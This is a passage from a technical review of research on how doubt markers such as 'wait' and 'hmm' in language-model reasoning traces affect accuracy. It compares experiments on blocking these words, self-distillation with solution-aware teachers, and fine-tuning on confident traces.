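Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that starts by giving each answer equal probability has an entropy of $\ln 1000 = 6.91$. R1's 7B student wrote about 14 doubt markers per 1,000 tokens, so take $\rho = 0.014$, and suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The bound is then $6.41/0.0007$, or about 9,150 tokens, which is within that student's typical response length. If each doubt removes only 0.005, the bound is about 91,500 tokens, far beyond the usual limits on response length.

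Each token lowers the entropy by at least $\rho\delta$ on average, so dividing the required drop by $\rho\delta$ gives the bound. However, the last doubt may push the entropy below $\eta$. The total drop then exceeds $H_0-\eta$, and one inequality in the proof is reversed. Using $\mathbb{E}[H_0]$ as the numerator fixes this, since entropy can't be negative, and raises the bound in the example only to about 9,870 tokens.

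The second, more important gap is that the proof assumes no token ever increases uncertainty. If the other tokens increased it by 0.001 on average, they would outweigh the 0.0007 reduction from doubts, and the model might never reach $\eta$.

The assumption about $\delta$ guarantees that every doubt helps by at least a fixed amount, so it follows almost immediately that a model which keeps producing doubts will make progress. Real doubts probably have no such minimum. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses by R1's 1.5B student that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. A doubt that appears mainly because the model has just written another one is unlikely to give the model much new information.

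### Confident errors and usable information

Low entropy also does not guarantee a correct answer. Kim and colleagues describe their result as convergence towards the correct answer, but the formula calculates entropy from the model's own probabilities, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer has an entropy of zero.

A helpful doubt may even have to raise the entropy. Suppose a model working on $2^{100}$ assigns these probabilities to the seven possible remainders before and after writing "I'm not sure that's right":

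| | Probability of 4 (wrong) | Probability of 2 (right) | Each of the other five | Entropy | Loss on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After line 4 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 4.61 |
| After line 5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.55 | 2.53 |

The doubt makes the right answer eight times as likely, but the entropy rises, which the theory rules out for a useful doubt. Under the theorem with $\eta = 0.5$, the model would count as having converged after line 4, when it was almost sure of the wrong answer.

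There is a further problem with the word "information". In Shannon's theory, which ignores the cost of computation, the question alone determines the remainder of $2^{100}$, so there is no uncertainty to remove. The model's internal assessment $Z_t$ adds nothing either, because the model computes it from the preceding text using fixed weights. Anyone with unlimited computing power could do the same, so

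$$I(Y;Z_t\mid s_{t-1}) = 0$$

Kim and colleagues allow this quantity to be positive. Randomly sampling the next token does not make the claim true, because the randomness is unrelated to the answer. The objection applies equally to procedural steps, but writing out a calculation clearly helps a model.

The claim makes more sense with a measure that takes the reasoner's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define one relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reasoner is able to use:

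$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees $X$, and $\varnothing$ means that it sees nothing. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains the same Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it, so decryption increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that transforming an input creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

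This measure also penalises confident errors, because it depends on the probability assigned to the true answer. For one particular model, a comparable measure of what a doubt $v$ contributes is the average change in the log-probability of the right answer $y^*$:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^*\mid s,v) - \log p_\theta(y^*\mid s)\big]$$

The doubt in the table gains 2.08. If the model had been 94% sure of the *right* answer and the doubt had lowered this to 52%, it would have lost 0.59. If one doubt in four occurs on a wrong path, the average gain is about 0.08. The numbers are invented, but they show how doubts could be worth having even when most are unnecessary, and how easily the average could turn negative.

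Usable information also suggests why putting an assessment into words might help. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can encode an answer in a form so complicated that a later predictor can extract little of it. Kim and colleagues go further and claim that an unspoken assessment cannot influence later tokens at all, which is too strong for a transformer, the kind of network these models use, because each layer can read what the layer below it computed at earlier tokens. An assessment formed in a middle layer therefore remains available to higher layers at later tokens, though lower layers can't read it unless the model writes it down.

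Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring such a gain, using the sphere problem. They tracked the statistical dependence between a model's internal activations and the activations for the right answer. This dependence fell to near zero in Qwen3-8B-Base, which was repeating itself, and stayed higher in the version fine-tuned on LIMO-v2, which stated doubts and recovered. A "hmm" alone did not raise it. But this was one problem, and the two models wrote entirely different solutions, so the doubts may not have caused the gap.

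### The dispute over "aha moments"

DeepSeek's excerpt of a model's output containing the phrase "aha moment" raised the question of whether such passages improve the answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for them in more than a million traces. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B with the type of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle solved by sliding vehicles out of the way to free a car. They used GPT-4o to label the traces that contained a shift, meaning a cue such as "wait" and a real change of strategy.

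| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are rare and generally harmful. For the 1.5B model, they report 2.57% accuracy for traces with a shift and 16.44% for the rest. This headline comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The gap in mathematics is better evidence, but it shrinks from 18 to about 8 percentage points when they compare attempts at the same problem. A similar comparison showed no clear effect among the fifth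 of mathematics traces with the highest entropy.

Even the remaining gap does not show that shifts do harm. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, and 60 stay on a sound path and succeed. The other 40 go wrong. The model shifts in ten of these and rescues three, while the 30 without a shift all fail. Accuracy is then 30% with a shift and 67% without, even though every rescue came from a shift. The experiment's prompts encouraged this pattern. The crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when one of its checks failed, and the others also encouraged it to reconsider after a failed check.

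d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha!" moment for a stricter case. The model must have failed the problem at every earlier stage of training, must rarely have changed course on it before, and must now do better when it does. Such cases were very rare. This counts against sudden insight during training, but a useful habit of checking would fail the definition simply by being frequent from the start.

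Their evidence on R1 itself is weak. They report its shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. R1 also solved only about 53% of MATH500 in their tests, compared with the 97.3% that DeepSeek measured, so their set-up probably lowered its score.

### Adding doubt

An experimenter can avoid this selection problem by deciding where the doubt appears. Kim and colleagues collected wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base at problems from AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH500. They cut each attempt off after 20, 50, 80 or 90% of its length and let the model continue from there, four times per condition. In one condition they added nothing. In the others they first inserted one of four phrases:

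- "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."
- The same sentence followed by "Let me reconsider."
- "Wait, is that correct?"
- "Wait, let me double-check."

The condition without a phrase is necessary because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck, especially if the cut comes before the mistake. Inserting a doubt corrected around 15% of the failed attempts, and the phrases did better than resampling alone in every setting. The gap was widest at the 90% cut, where resampling almost never helped. None of the phrases identified the mistake, so the models must have been able to find some of their own errors once interrupted.

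The exact wording made little difference, though the phrases beginning with "wait" did slightly better than those beginning with "hmm". "Wait, is that correct?" contains no first-person pronoun. The experiment did not isolate the pronoun's effect, but its results don't suggest that a doubt has to mention the reasoner.

It is less clear that the doubt itself was responsible. Kim and colleagues did not insert a neutral sentence, such as "Let us continue with the next step", for comparison. At the 90% cut, a model is usually about to state its answer, and any interruption might let it keep working. They also used only failed attempts, so the inserted doubts could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

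A second experiment by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro includes both kinds of attempt. After the model's first answer, they asked it again, adding the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in mathematics, by less than half a percentage point on crosswords, and by almost nothing on Rush Hour. Of 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

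Those counts mean that the second pass fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had twice as many wrong answers to begin with. If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $g$ the share of wrong answers fixed and $l$ the share of right answers spoiled, the change is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,g - a\,l$$

At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose about 14 points. A stronger model would probably keep its right answers more often, but the formula shows why a cue that helps a weak model on hard problems might not help a strong one. It may also explain why the cue helped more when the first answer had high entropy, if those answers were wrong more often.

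The cue again mixes doubt with a closing request for step-by-step reasoning, which can improve answers without any expression of doubt. Ordinary resampling would also change some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, although it would not raise average accuracy.

### Blocking the words

The reverse intervention stops a model from writing doubt markers. At each token, the experimenter lowers the markers' scores so far that the model almost never selects them. When Kim and colleagues did this with nine markers in R1's 14B and 32B students, performance dropped by around 10%. The students sometimes expressed doubt in other words, so the drop may understate how much doubt helps.

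Two papers from June 2025 seem to contradict this result. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked 17 words and concluded that explicit self-reflection is not essential. Ding and colleagues blocked eight expressions in the 1.5B model distilled from R1 and reported a slightly higher average score. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy in per cent before and after blocking. The last row comes from Ding and colleagues and the others from Wang and colleagues.

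| Model | Type of training, as classed by Wang and colleagues | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | reinforcement learning | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | distillation | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
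| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | distillation | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 |
| R1's 7B student | distillation | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |
| R1's 1.5B student | distillation | 55.4 → 57.2 | 21.8 → 20.1 | 20.4 → 18.8 |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the models are separated by how they were trained. The three models trained by reinforcement learning neither gained nor lost consistently on the AIME, and changes of two or three points on 30 problems mean little. All five distilled models that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy on both the 2024 and 2025 exams, by an average of 6 and 13 points respectively. These results agree with those of Kim and colleagues for distilled models. The claim that models don't need "wait"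 holds mainly for those trained by reinforcement learning, and even in that group, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond.

The size of the losses on the 2025 test is uncertain. Before blocking, the distilled Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored above the 32B model, which is unexpected and may have exaggerated their drops. Model size could also explain part of the contrast within the Qwen3 family, since the one model trained by reinforcement learning is also the largest. Size can't easily explain why the 32B model distilled from R1 lost accuracy while QwQ-32B did not.

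Differences between the word lists don't explain the disagreement either. The 17-word list is the broadest and includes "but", "check", "verify", "another" and "again", so it blocks words for control moves as well as doubt. If word choice were decisive, this list should have done the most damage, yet it did little harm to QwQ-32B. The difficulty of the test does matter. The distilled models lost little on the AMC, where they presumably had fewer mistakes to catch.

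The token limit explains much of the result from Ding and colleagues. They stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768. The 1.5B student's normal AIME 2024 responses averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have been cut off before they reached an answer. The student scored 21.8%, compared with 28.9% in DeepSeek's tests, which allowed longer responses. Blocking the words shortened the average response to 5,694 tokens, so more of them could finish. The gain from finishing more responses could hide a loss in reasoning quality.

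Ding and colleagues' error analysis supports the same conclusion. The share of failures they blame on excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, other kinds of failure must have become several times more common. The small average gain they report also appears to be an arithmetic error. The printed averages rise from 43.9 to 44.0, but the six test scores average 41.5 before blocking and 40.9 after.

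Ding and colleagues also found twice as many of these words in wrong responses as in right ones. Hard problems lead to both longer responses and more errors, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between traces with and without a shift.

Models trained by reinforcement learning may cope better when words like "wait" are blocked because they can start a check without them. With these words blocked, Qwen3-32B solved an algebra problem in a much shorter trace, but it still rejected an invalid root and verified the result in both original equations. Its normal trace went through essentially the same algebra five times. A distilled student may depend more on "wait" because it learned to check by imitating text in which "wait" usually came first. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

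The distilled models may lose some accuracy because blocking common words forces them to write text unlike their training data, rather than because they can't express doubt. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the vision-language model QvQ-72B-Preview switched to Chinese for "any" and "another" and to Spanish for "other", though none of these words expresses doubt by itself. None of the three groups blocked neutral words of similar frequency, which would show how much accuracy a model loses from the disruption alone.

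## Training students on traces without stated doubt

A model trained on traces that contain little doubt no longer tends to write words that express it, which avoids the disruption of blocking those words during generation. Researchers have produced such traces by telling the model that writes them not to express doubt, by showing it the solution while it writes, and by penalising the words directly.

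### Fine-tuning on a model's own confident traces

In their paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues gave five models mathematics problems with the added instruction "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps." For each model they collected 800 traces that ended in the right answer, and then fine-tuned the model on them. Each model learned only from its own text and never saw a solution. These are the AIME 2024 scores, with the number of problems solved out of 30:

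| Model | Before | After | Before, at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% (4) | 6.7% (2) | 13.3% (4) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 3.3% (1) | 13.3% (4) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% (5) | 10.0% (3) | 16.7% (5) |
| R1's 7B student | 50.0% (15) | 30.0% (9) | not reported |
| R1's 32B student | 80.0% (24) | 43.3% (13) | 50.0% (15) |

The last column makes the largest drop much less certain. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Kim and colleagues mostly measured pass@1 at temperature 0, but for the original models they reported the better result from 0 and 0.7. Before fine-tuning, the 32B student solved 24 problems at 0.7 and only 15 at 0. They do not state the temperature used after fine-tuning. If it was 0, the drop at the same temperature is from 15 problems to 13.

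All five scores fell, which is some evidence of a real effect, though the four comparisons available at temperature 0 each differ by only two or three problems. The three Qwen models rarely expressed doubt or corrected themselves to begin with, so the instruction had little doubt to remove, yet their reported scores fell by two to four problems. Something other than the removal of doubt, either another change in the traces or chance, must account for much of that drop.

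One possible explanation is the selection of problems. A model told to proceed directly will mostly succeed on easier problems, so its 800 traces may show only how to handle those. The instruction probably also discouraged checks and second attempts. After fine-tuning, the R1 students expressed less doubt and also made fewer proactive corrections.

### Adding doubt with 800 traces

Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse test, fine-tuning several models on the 800 traces of LIMO-v2, which are rich in stated doubt. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base improved quickly on AIME 2024, by a factor of up to 2.6, which takes a score of 5 problems to 13. The temperature settings strengthen this result, because the fine-tuned models always ran at 0 while the original models kept their better score across temperatures.

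Other models of similar size and initial accuracy got substantially worse when trained on the same data. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the probability each model assigned to words such as "wait" and "alternatively" before training. These words were unusual for the models that improved, but within the range of what they might write, and far outside that range for the models that got worse.

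The fine-tuning loss makes part of this plausible. It pushes up a "wait" with probability 0.0001 almost as hard as one with probability 0.02, but the rarer one has to rise much further, and 800 examples may be too few. Still, a model that only failed to learn "wait" should have stayed about as good as it was. A drop in performance needs another cause. Perhaps the student learned to write at R1's length without learning to recover from mistakes.

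The probability of "wait" could also reflect how many long worked deliberations were in a model's pretraining data. More of them would make "wait" more likely and would probably also make R1's checks, restarts and vocabulary easier to learn. Kim and colleagues did not vary the doubt in LIMO-v2 while keeping the rest of the traces the same, so the gains can only be attributed to R1-style traces as a whole. The gains do support the claim that 800 examples can change a model's reasoning habits, since a set that small can't teach much mathematics.

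### Traces written with the solution in view

A trace writer who already has the solution has less reason to doubt. The solution is then privileged information, because the student won't have it when it solves new problems. In their self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues measured what such information does to a trace. They took the 100 hard problems on which they had counted the doubt markers of R1's 7B student, and varied what else the prompt contained:

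| Added to the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Doubt markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct response without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct response with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The marker count fell by a factor of about 21 between the first row and the last, because responses were a seventh as long and contained a third as many markers per token.

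In the second row, removing the trace left a written answer of about 640 tokens, which normally includes the final result. Given this answer, the model still wrote nearly as much as before and expressed doubt at nearly the same rate. Having a complete line of reasoning to follow therefore suppressed most of the doubt, while knowing the answer did little to suppress it.

Kim and colleagues rank the four prompts by how much information they carry about an ideal response. The ranking fits the counts, but they show only that the full response carries at least as much information as the two contexts in the middle, not which of those two carries more. A simpler description is that the prompts leave the model with different amounts of work to do.

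They then built two training sets of 800 correct responses each. In one, the student had worked unaided and wrote about 12,000 tokens per response. In the other, it had the full solution in view and wrote about 2,000. They fine-tuned the same 7B student on each set:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
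| Solution-guided traces | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

On AIME 2024, these averages correspond to 16.4, 15.3 and 6.1 problems. The unaided set is the control that the earlier experiment lacked. Fine-tuning a model on its own traces did little harm by itself, so some property of the solution-guided traces caused the damage. The 26-point loss on MATH500's 500 problems is also far too large to be due to chance.

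Kim and colleagues print a trace from each set for the same problem, which is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9×9 board so that none attacks another and all stand on one colour. The unaided trace goes through several counting methods, some of them rejected, before it splits the white squares into two groups, those in odd rows and odd columns and those in even rows and even columns. The guided trace goes almost directly to that split. Both end with the answer 40,320.

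Both traces also begin "Alright, so I have this problem", and the guided one continues "Hmm, okay, let's break this down". The first person and the self-addressed cues remained, but most of the search was gone. A student can therefore learn from first-person traces and still lose more than half of its AIME score. No experiment in this section removes only the first person, so these results don't show what would happen if an editor removed the "I" and kept the search.

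Trace length, rather than doubt, could explain the result. The guided set contains about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 9.6 million in the unaided set. A student trained on the guided set learns to finish after about 2,000 tokens on problems that normally take it far more. Kim and colleagues did not train on doubt-rich traces of 2,000 tokens or on long traces with the doubt edited out.

Training on guided traces could also harm the student because they rely on knowledge it lacks. The model writing a guided trace can choose the right method at once because the solution is in its prompt. The student has to predict that choice from the problem alone. At test time it will choose just as quickly, but without a solution to guide it. This harm could occur even if the guided traces contained as many doubts as the unaided ones, because the doubts would have no bearing on the choice of method.

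The first experiment avoids this second problem because its instruction to proceed directly revealed no solution. The 7B student solved six fewer problems after training in that experiment, compared with about ten fewer after training on guided traces. The larger drop with guided traces is consistent with harm from hidden knowledge, but the experiments used different training problems and sampling settings, so the comparison is rough.

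### A teacher that scores the student's own text

On-policy self-distillation applies privileged information in a different way. The student writes a response $y$ to a problem $x$ without help. A teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, reads the same response with the solution $c$ added to its prompt, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student towards them. In the form that Kim and colleagues give, the loss is

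$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to token $t$. Unlike ordinary distillation, this trains the student on text that contains its own mistakes. If the teacher raised the probability of "wait" after those mistakes, the student could learn to doubt in the right places.

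In practice the teacher tended to do the opposite. Kim and colleagues measured the gap between teacher and student at each token of the student's text. The gap was up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm" and about twice the average at "Wait". After training on some 14,000 mathematics problems, R1's 7B student lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score and 15% of its AMC23 score. Qwen3-8B lost 12.1% of its AIME 2024 score and Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9%, both in thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the 7B student from 54.7% to 56.0%.

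The number of uncertainty expressions per response, as counted by GPT-5.4, rose from about 21 to 24.4 with reinforcement learning and fell to 9.2 with self-distillation. The student's average next-token entropy also fell, from 0.378 to 0.248. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a real reduction in internal uncertainty. If so, the reduction was harmful, because the student solved fewer problems as it became more certain of its next word.

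One of their examples shows how such a student goes wrong. The task is to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. The self-distilled student worked out that each column's digits must sum to 9 and that the top row must sum to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The right answer is 45. The trace is still in the first person, opening with "Okay, so I need to figure out", and it checks that the sample grid in the question satisfies both conditions, but it doesn't check the count, where the error was.

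#### The same teacher with and without the solution

The best-controlled evidence on privileged teachers comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher, once with the solution in the teacher's prompt and once without it. The table also includes a run in which a copy of the student was the teacher. The AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) each supplied 30 problems.

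| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2 | 39.8 | 21.5 | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, no solution | 54.0 | 38.5 | 25.2 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, with solution | 46.7 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 2.54 |
| Copy of the student, with solution | 43.5 | 30.2 | 18.5 | not reported |

The larger teacher raised the student's average score by 2.0 points without the solution in its prompt and lowered it by 2.2 points with the solution. Both runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so the limit can't explain the difference. Including the solution caused the drop, and the student's use of "wait" fell by a third along with its accuracy.

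Kaur and colleagues also scored fixed passages of student text with both teachers. In an attempt that was heading for a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The teacher with the solution assigned that "wait" a probability about 0.7% as large as the student's. The teacher's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, and text that follows a worked solution rarely contains hesitation, whether or not hesitation would help this student.

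Average scores fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five models that learned from copies of themselves. The harm appeared when the models could write 32,000 tokens or more. Under limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained versions matched or beat the originals because they finished sooner. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, which is consistent with the small effect of a bare answer on R1's 7B student.

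By comparison, the wording changed only modestly. Per 1,000 tokens, verification words such as "check" fell by 17%, hedges such as "maybe" by 4%, and words such as "wait" and "actually" by 2%. Kaur and colleagues suspect a wider effect on points where several continuations are plausible, and do not claim that the missing words caused the lower scores. Doubt words mark only some of these points, whose share of a typical trace fell from 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher had the full solution.

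#### Where doubt and accuracy come apart

Other experiments fit this pattern less consistently. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that marker density and accuracy fell together in Qwen3-1.7B when both student and teacher used thinking mode. But in *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), self-distillation made doubt markers more common. A modified method kept their frequency stable and produced shorter, more accurate responses, with fewer markers in the correct ones (12.1 per 1,000 tokens, against 16.4). Under both methods, wrong responses contained more markers than correct ones, but hard problems could again explain both the errors and the extra markers.

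Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested the suppression account more directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its short replies without reasoning traces in one set of runs and on its long traces in another, then tested it in thinking mode. Training on the short replies raised accuracy, while training on the long traces lowered it. In both kinds of text, the teacher, which had the solution, lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check". Lowering the probability of these words is therefore not enough to predict a drop in accuracy.

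Zhang and colleagues also removed or reduced the loss at doubt markers such as "wait". The trained students' use of these words stayed within about 1% of its previous rate, and their accuracy changed by less than a point. This is limited evidence against the importance of doubt markers, because the change was made only in training on short replies, which was already helping. Whether it would rescue a student trained on long traces remains untested. Leaving "wait" out of the loss also doesn't fully prevent training from changing how the student uses it, because updates at neighbouring tokens change the same weights.

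In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the worked solution to a different problem. Qwen3-8B without thinking mode improved from 28.5% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.0% when the teacher had the right solution. A worked solution in the prompt evidently changes how the teacher writes, apart from anything it reveals about the problem at hand. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same model in the same mode fell from 25% to 23% when the teacher had the right solution, so the training data and method matter a great deal.

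The students' own text contains clearer evidence of hidden knowledge. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed trained students justifying a step by citing a reference solution they had never been given. The researchers then added two steering vectors to the teacher's activations, one to discourage mentions of the reference and one to encourage reconsideration. The students went back to reconsidering at their original rate, and their accuracy on AIME and HMMT problems improved over plain self-distillation. Because the method combines two corrections, the improvement can't be credited to reconsideration alone.

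Asking the teacher to express doubt was less effective. When Kim and colleagues told it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, with the solution still in view, its responses contained 31.4 markers in 3,098 tokens, or about 10 per 1,000. This was roughly twice the rate without the request and most of the way back to its rate without the solution. A student trained with this teacher did slightly better but still lost much of its accuracy. When the teacher can see the solution, its expressions of doubt may not correspond to any real uncertainty.

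### Penalising the words directly

A test of doubt itself should leave the solution out altogether. Kim and colleagues came closest by training R1's 7B student with ordinary reinforcement learning and changing only the credit for doubt markers. For the ten marker words, they replaced the attempt's usual advantage $A_t$ with

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5)$$

In the earlier example with 4 successes in 16 attempts, a "wait" in a correct attempt now gets −0.5, while the algebra around it still gets +1.7. A "wait" in a wrong attempt still gets −0.6, so training discourages the word even where it led to the correct answer.

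The student gave shorter responses and scored lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop was smaller than under self-distillation, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to forms of doubt that the ten words don't cover. They call the result causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. This is fair in one respect, because they intervened on the words and there was no teacher with a solution that could have caused the drop.

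However, the penalty acts on words rather than on doubt. The list includes "check", and a student that avoids the word may verify less, even where it was confident and would have verified anyway. "Alternatively" often introduces a second method. The score could therefore have dropped because the student checked its work less and tried fewer methods. The responses also became shorter, and the comparison does not control for length. Penalising ten equally common neutral words, such as "so" and "then", would show how much of the harm comes from training against frequent words in successful attempts.

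Another control would rewrite each doubt as an impersonal instruction. The invented trace about $2^{100}$ would lose "Hmm, I'm not sure that's right" but keep "Check with the cycle of 3", the contradiction and the repair. If a student trained on such traces kept its accuracy, that accuracy would come from the checks rather than the stated doubt. None of these experiments made that comparison. The penalty, like the solution-guided traces, also left the pronouns unchanged.

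### When doubt is dispensable

Removing doubt seemed to help in chemistry. Kim and colleagues examined published training logs for SDPO, the self-distillation method they had adapted for mathematics. On a set of chemistry questions, SDPO shortened responses considerably and raised the score faster than reinforcement learning did. Its developers had reported similar results for other sciences, tool use and programming, with shorter responses and fewer doubt markers.

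Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the variety of problems the model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are a tenth of the same set. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere. A model trained on one procedure hundreds of times can presumably carry it out without checking whether it is the right one.

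In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained without thinking mode on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems, using either self-distillation or reinforcement learning. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to lower the training score relative to reinforcement learning. Under reinforcement learning, responses became longer and contained more doubt markers as the number of problems increased.

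On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, self-distillation lowered the model's scores, and the drop was largest with the fewest training problems. More varied training therefore reduced the harm on new problems, although it made confident answers less successful on the training problems. Both findings make sense if what matters is how much the test problems differ from the training problems. Confident, direct answers would work on problems similar to those in training and fail on others, and almost any test problem would be unfamiliar to a student trained on only eight.

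Memorisation could produce the same pattern. A model trained repeatedly on one problem can learn its answer and then give it without doubt or reasoning. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of problems rather than the number of types, and the two training methods they compared differ in much more than their effect on doubt. Applying the marker penalty to the chemistry questions would test the account more directly. If doubt is unnecessary there, the penalised model should score as well as an ordinary one on the six familiar types, but worse on a seventh.

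## Whether students learn from the wording or from the order of steps

The solution-guided traces kept the "I" and the "hmm" but lost most of the search, and the student trained on them did badly. This suggests that a student benefits more from the sequence of attempts, checks and corrections than from the phrases around it. Two experiments from early 2025 tested this more directly. What students learn was attributed to "style" in one and to "structure" in the other, but their conclusions agree more than those labels suggest.

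### Imitating R1's manner with another model

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, searched 16,710 successful R1 traces for "pivots", stock phrases that mark a turn in the reasoning. They distinguish four types:

| Type of pivot | Examples | Average per trace | Traces that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realization | "Wait", "Oh", "Actually" | 19.0 | 98.6% |
| Verification | "Let me check" | 1.4 | 89.6% |
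| Exploration | "What if", "Another approach" | 16.1 | 87.0% |
| Integration | "Now I see how", "Therefore" | 67.6 | 100% |

Almost two thirds of the pivots are integration phrases, and the search patterns for these include "therefore", which is common in textbook proofs. So a high pivot count is not evidence of frequent doubt or a first-person voice.

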